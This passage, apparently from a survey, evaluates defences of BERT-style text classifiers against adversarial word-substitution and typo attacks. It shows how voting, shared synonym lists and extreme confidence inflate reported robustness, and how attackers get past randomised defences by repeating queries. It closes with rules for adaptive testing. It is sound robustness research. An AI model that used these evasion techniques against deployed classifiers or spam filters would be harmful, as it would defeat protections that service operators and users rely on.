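In a separate test on news, widening the search by raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 and then removing the limit increased accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 36.1% and then 45.8%. It did not help under BERT-Attack, where accuracy at the same three settings was 43.6%, 40.0% and 42.5%.

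Later results are less favourable. Hou and colleagues also removed the length limit from FreeLB and attacked the model on short film reviews. Its accuracy was 26.2% under TextFooler, compared with 16.0% for an ordinarily trained model, but under their white-box attack TextGrad the two models scored 7.3% and 6.0%. More than half of TextGrad's attacks change a sentence's meaning, so the TextGrad figures understate both models' robustness, but they show little advantage for FreeLB.

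Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, ran FreeLB with five steps and a limit too large to take effect, so their version is close to FreeLB++ with fewer steps. Under TextFooler, accuracy on short reviews was 8.6% with this defence and 6.6% with none. They added no cap on changed words to the attacks' standard settings.

Moon and colleagues left FreeLB++ out of their comparison, citing a reproducibility problem that users had reported on its code page. They also found that the robustness of ordinary FreeLB varied greatly between training runs. Across three runs with RoBERTa on IMDB, its accuracy under attack ranged from 0.2% to 17.3%. Raina and colleagues corrected for extreme confidence when they tested FreeLB, but apparently no one has tested FreeLB++ this way.

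### Sharing the attacker's synonym list

SAFER, DNE and ASCC all need a list of synonyms, and their inventors had given attacker and defender the same one. Li and colleagues measured how much this helps, using TextFooler on news:

| Defence | Knows the attacker's list | Has its own list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

Defenders gained 11 to 16 points by knowing the attackers' synonym list. Even when the two sides used separate lists, about 70% of the words in the defenders' lists also had an entry in the attackers', and for those words the attackers' lists included 73% of the defenders' synonyms. An attack whose list overlapped less with the defenders' might do more damage.

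### Votes and averaged logits

SAFER and RanMASK classify many random variants of a text and combine the answers. They can average the variants' logits or let each variant cast one vote. This choice hardly affects clean accuracy, but it changed accuracy under TextFooler enormously:

| Defence | Averaged logits | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% |
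| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Suppose the model labels all 100 variants of a news item "sport", each with a logit margin of 4, and swapping in a synonym reduces every margin to 3. With averaging, the attacker sees the drop, keeps the synonym and tries further changes. With voting, the result is 100 to 0 before and after the swap, so the synonym looks useless. When RanMASK hides 90% of the words, the predictions for its variants differ more often, so the attacker can recover some of the missing signal from the vote shares.

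Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaged logits for comparing defences. Moon and colleagues found the same effect in their defence RSMI, which adds noise inside the network and hides influential words. On news, its accuracy under TextFooler was 63.2% with averaged logits and 85.4% with votes.

### Can a defender simply hide the scores?

Attackers can manage without scores, so the higher figures may not be realistic even for a deployed service that hides its logits. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) introduced a word-substitution attack that uses only the top label. It starts from a heavily altered text that the model already gets wrong, then uses a population-based search to make the text as similar to the original as it can while the label stays wrong. *HQA-Attack* (2024) also needs only the label and a set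 of synonyms.

Hoang and colleagues tested an undefended BERT with a hard-label attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels, not its confidence scores. The attack succeeded on 38% of the texts it tried and left the model with 58.3% accuracy, so hiding the scores did not make the model safe.

They then added their defence, AdvFooler, which puts random noise into every layer each time the model runs. It needs no retraining and made the model only 2.6% slower, whereas SAFER and RanMASK took about 23 times as long as plain BERT. Accuracy under the hard-label attack rose to between 78.8% and 85.7%, depending on the amount of noise. The noise often made the attacker stop at a text that had fooled the model by luck, so an altered text counted as a success only if the model got it wrong in most of five repeated runs.

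AdvFooler also raised accuracy under TextFooler, from 36.8% to 50.1% on news and from 11.9% to 49.1% on IMDB. But Hoang and colleagues' own analysis suggests that an attacker could get around the defence by repeating each query and averaging the results. The noise scatters a word's measured importance around its true value, so averaging would recover roughly the original ranking. They acknowledge that they did not test this attack.

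The evidence for the detector RS&V has the same gap. SAFER and RanMASK with votes appear to have no published hard-label test.

### What repeated queries do to randomness

Moon and colleagues provide indirect evidence from text. They trained a model on randomly masked inputs and attacked it while it averaged its predictions over different numbers of masked copies. With one word masked per copy, attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time when the model used a single copy, 98.0% with five and 100% with 50. The model became easier to attack as averaging made its answers steadier, and they conclude that its robustness came largely from confusing the attacker. An attacker could get similarly steady answers by sending the same text many times.

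More direct tests come from images. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, considered an attacker who sends one unchanged image again and again. If a randomised model classifies it correctly with probability p each time, the chance that it does so N times in a row is

p^N.

If a randomised model has a 99% chance of resisting each independent try, its chance of resisting 100 tries is 37%. A model that uses the same random numbers for every query gives the same answer to a repeated query, so repeating it doesn't help the attacker. In image tests, randomised smoothing became less robust than the version with fixed random numbers as the number of tries grew.

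Lucas and colleagues also tested whether three image defences needed randomness to resist a white-box attack. Randomised smoothing and an energy-based defence were about as robust with fixed noise as with random noise. The third defence, which cleans images with a diffusion model, fell from 88% to 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, but recovered fully when it alternated between three. Most of the protection came from averaging or cleaning the image.

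Another image study, *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022), supports the defenders. It tested three hard-label attacks on a smoothed classifier, with up to 2,000 queries per image. The noise forced the attackers to make larger changes, and it hindered them more when the classifier used fewer random samples per answer. These attacks look for the exact point at which the label changes, and noise makes that point harder to find.

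The two studies are compatible, because randomness increases the number of queries an attacker needs without removing the adversarial examples. TextFooler typically uses around 350 queries per news item in the benchmark, so an attacker who sent each query 100 times to average out the noise would need about 35,000. A service could make that impractical by limiting each user's queries. The limit would not stop an attacker who has a copy of the model, and a spammer whose message gets through only occasionally can keep sending it.

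### Rules for an adaptive test

Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) worked on images, but their methods carry over to text. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack strategy would have broken all thirteen of their targets, so a tester has to find the weakest part of each defence and aim at it. For text, this suggests five rules:

1. Attack the whole system, including any corrector or detector. The rare-word detector FGWS lost most of its benefit when attackers did this.
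2. Don't let the defence define the attack. Synonyms should come from a list the defender hasn't seen, and typos should not follow rules the defender chose.
3. Restore any signal the defence hides. The tester can replace votes with logits, rescale extreme confidence and average over random draws. If a spelling corrector blocks the gradient, the tester can run the corrector normally but compute gradients as though it had left the text unchanged.
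4. Run several kinds of attack and count a text as robust only if it survives all of them.
5. Raise the number of queries and search steps until accuracy stops falling.

The fourth rule changes how the defences in the 2021 benchmark compare. FreeLB++ beat RanMASK by 13.6 points under TextFooler on news, but a defence's accuracy against all three attacks together can't exceed its lowest accuracy against any one of them. That upper limit is 41.8% for FreeLB++, 38.6% for adding attacked texts, 37.9% for RanMASK and 19.1% for no defence.

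Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark shows why the third rule matters. It compares seven existing defences and one new one on six datasets, and attacks the full test sets. Training at a high temperature gave the best results by a wide margin. On short film reviews, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler by 38 points, from 9.9% to 47.8%. Such training makes models very confident, which can mislead score-based attacks. The paper does not report rescaling the confidence before attacking. When Raina and colleagues rescaled it on the same collection of reviews, with a different training temperature, the gain was only eight points. Much of the gain in Wang and Lin's benchmark may therefore come from gradient masking.

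The new defence, TTSO++, reached 49.4%. It adjusts the training temperature to the model's uncertainty:

T = 10 + 0.5 × H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With two labels the entropy is at most 0.69, so T stays between 10 and 10.35, almost the same as a fixed temperature.

### The defence families side by side

For each family of defences, the next table compares one of the higher accuracies reported under attack with the result from its hardest test. The rows should not be read as a ranking because the datasets and models differ. Figures in brackets are for an undefended model in the same hardest test.

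| Defence | High reported result | Hardest test | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted embeddings (FreeLB++) | 55.9%, news, TextBugger | TextGrad on FreeLB without its limit, short reviews | 7.3% (6.0%) |
| Synonym regions (ASCC) | 77.1%, IMDB, PWWS | TextGrad, short reviews | 7.0% (6.0%) |
| Training on TextGrad's word swaps | 55.9%, short reviews, TextGrad | BERT-Attack, which training did not use | 32.0% (12.6%) |
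| High-temperature training | 66.2%, short reviews, TextBugger | TextFooler with rescaled confidence | 26.8% (18.8%) |
| Spelling correction | 75.0%, short reviews, one typo | Charmer with free edits | 0% (0%) |
| Shared codes for typos | 71.3%, six tasks, every permitted typo | Charmer with free edits | 0% (0%); the guarantee holds for the permitted typos |
| Rare-word detection (FGWS) | 75.8%, news, PWWS | PWWS run on the detector too | 45.4% (37.1%) |
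| Random synonyms with votes (SAFER) | 78.6%, news, TextFooler | The same attack with averaged logits | 31.8% (19.1%) |
| Noise inside the network (AdvFooler) | 85.7%, hard-label attack | No attack that averages repeated queries | Unknown |
| Interval bounds | 75.0%, IMDB, genetic attack | Proof covering every listed synonym | 74.2%; no guarantee for other words |
| Random deletion (AdaptDel) | 94.0%, spam, TextFooler | No attack that averages repeated queries | A proof for a few edits; unknown beyond them |

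When each defence without a robustness proof is judged by its hardest test, training on TextGrad's word swaps kept the largest gain, at 19 points. That test used BERT-Attack, a standard attack that nobody had adapted to this defence. The training also lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 81.5%.
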